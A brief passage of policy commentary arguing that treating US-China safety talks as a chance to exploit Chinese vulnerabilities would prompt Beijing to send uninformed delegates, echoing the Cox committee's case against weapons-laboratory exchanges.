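An American who recommends safety talks as a chance to find and exploit China's vulnerabilities gives Chinese security officials the same argument that the Cox committee used against the weapons laboratories' exchange. Beijing could respond by sending delegates who know very little, which would make the talks useless for both safety and intelligence.
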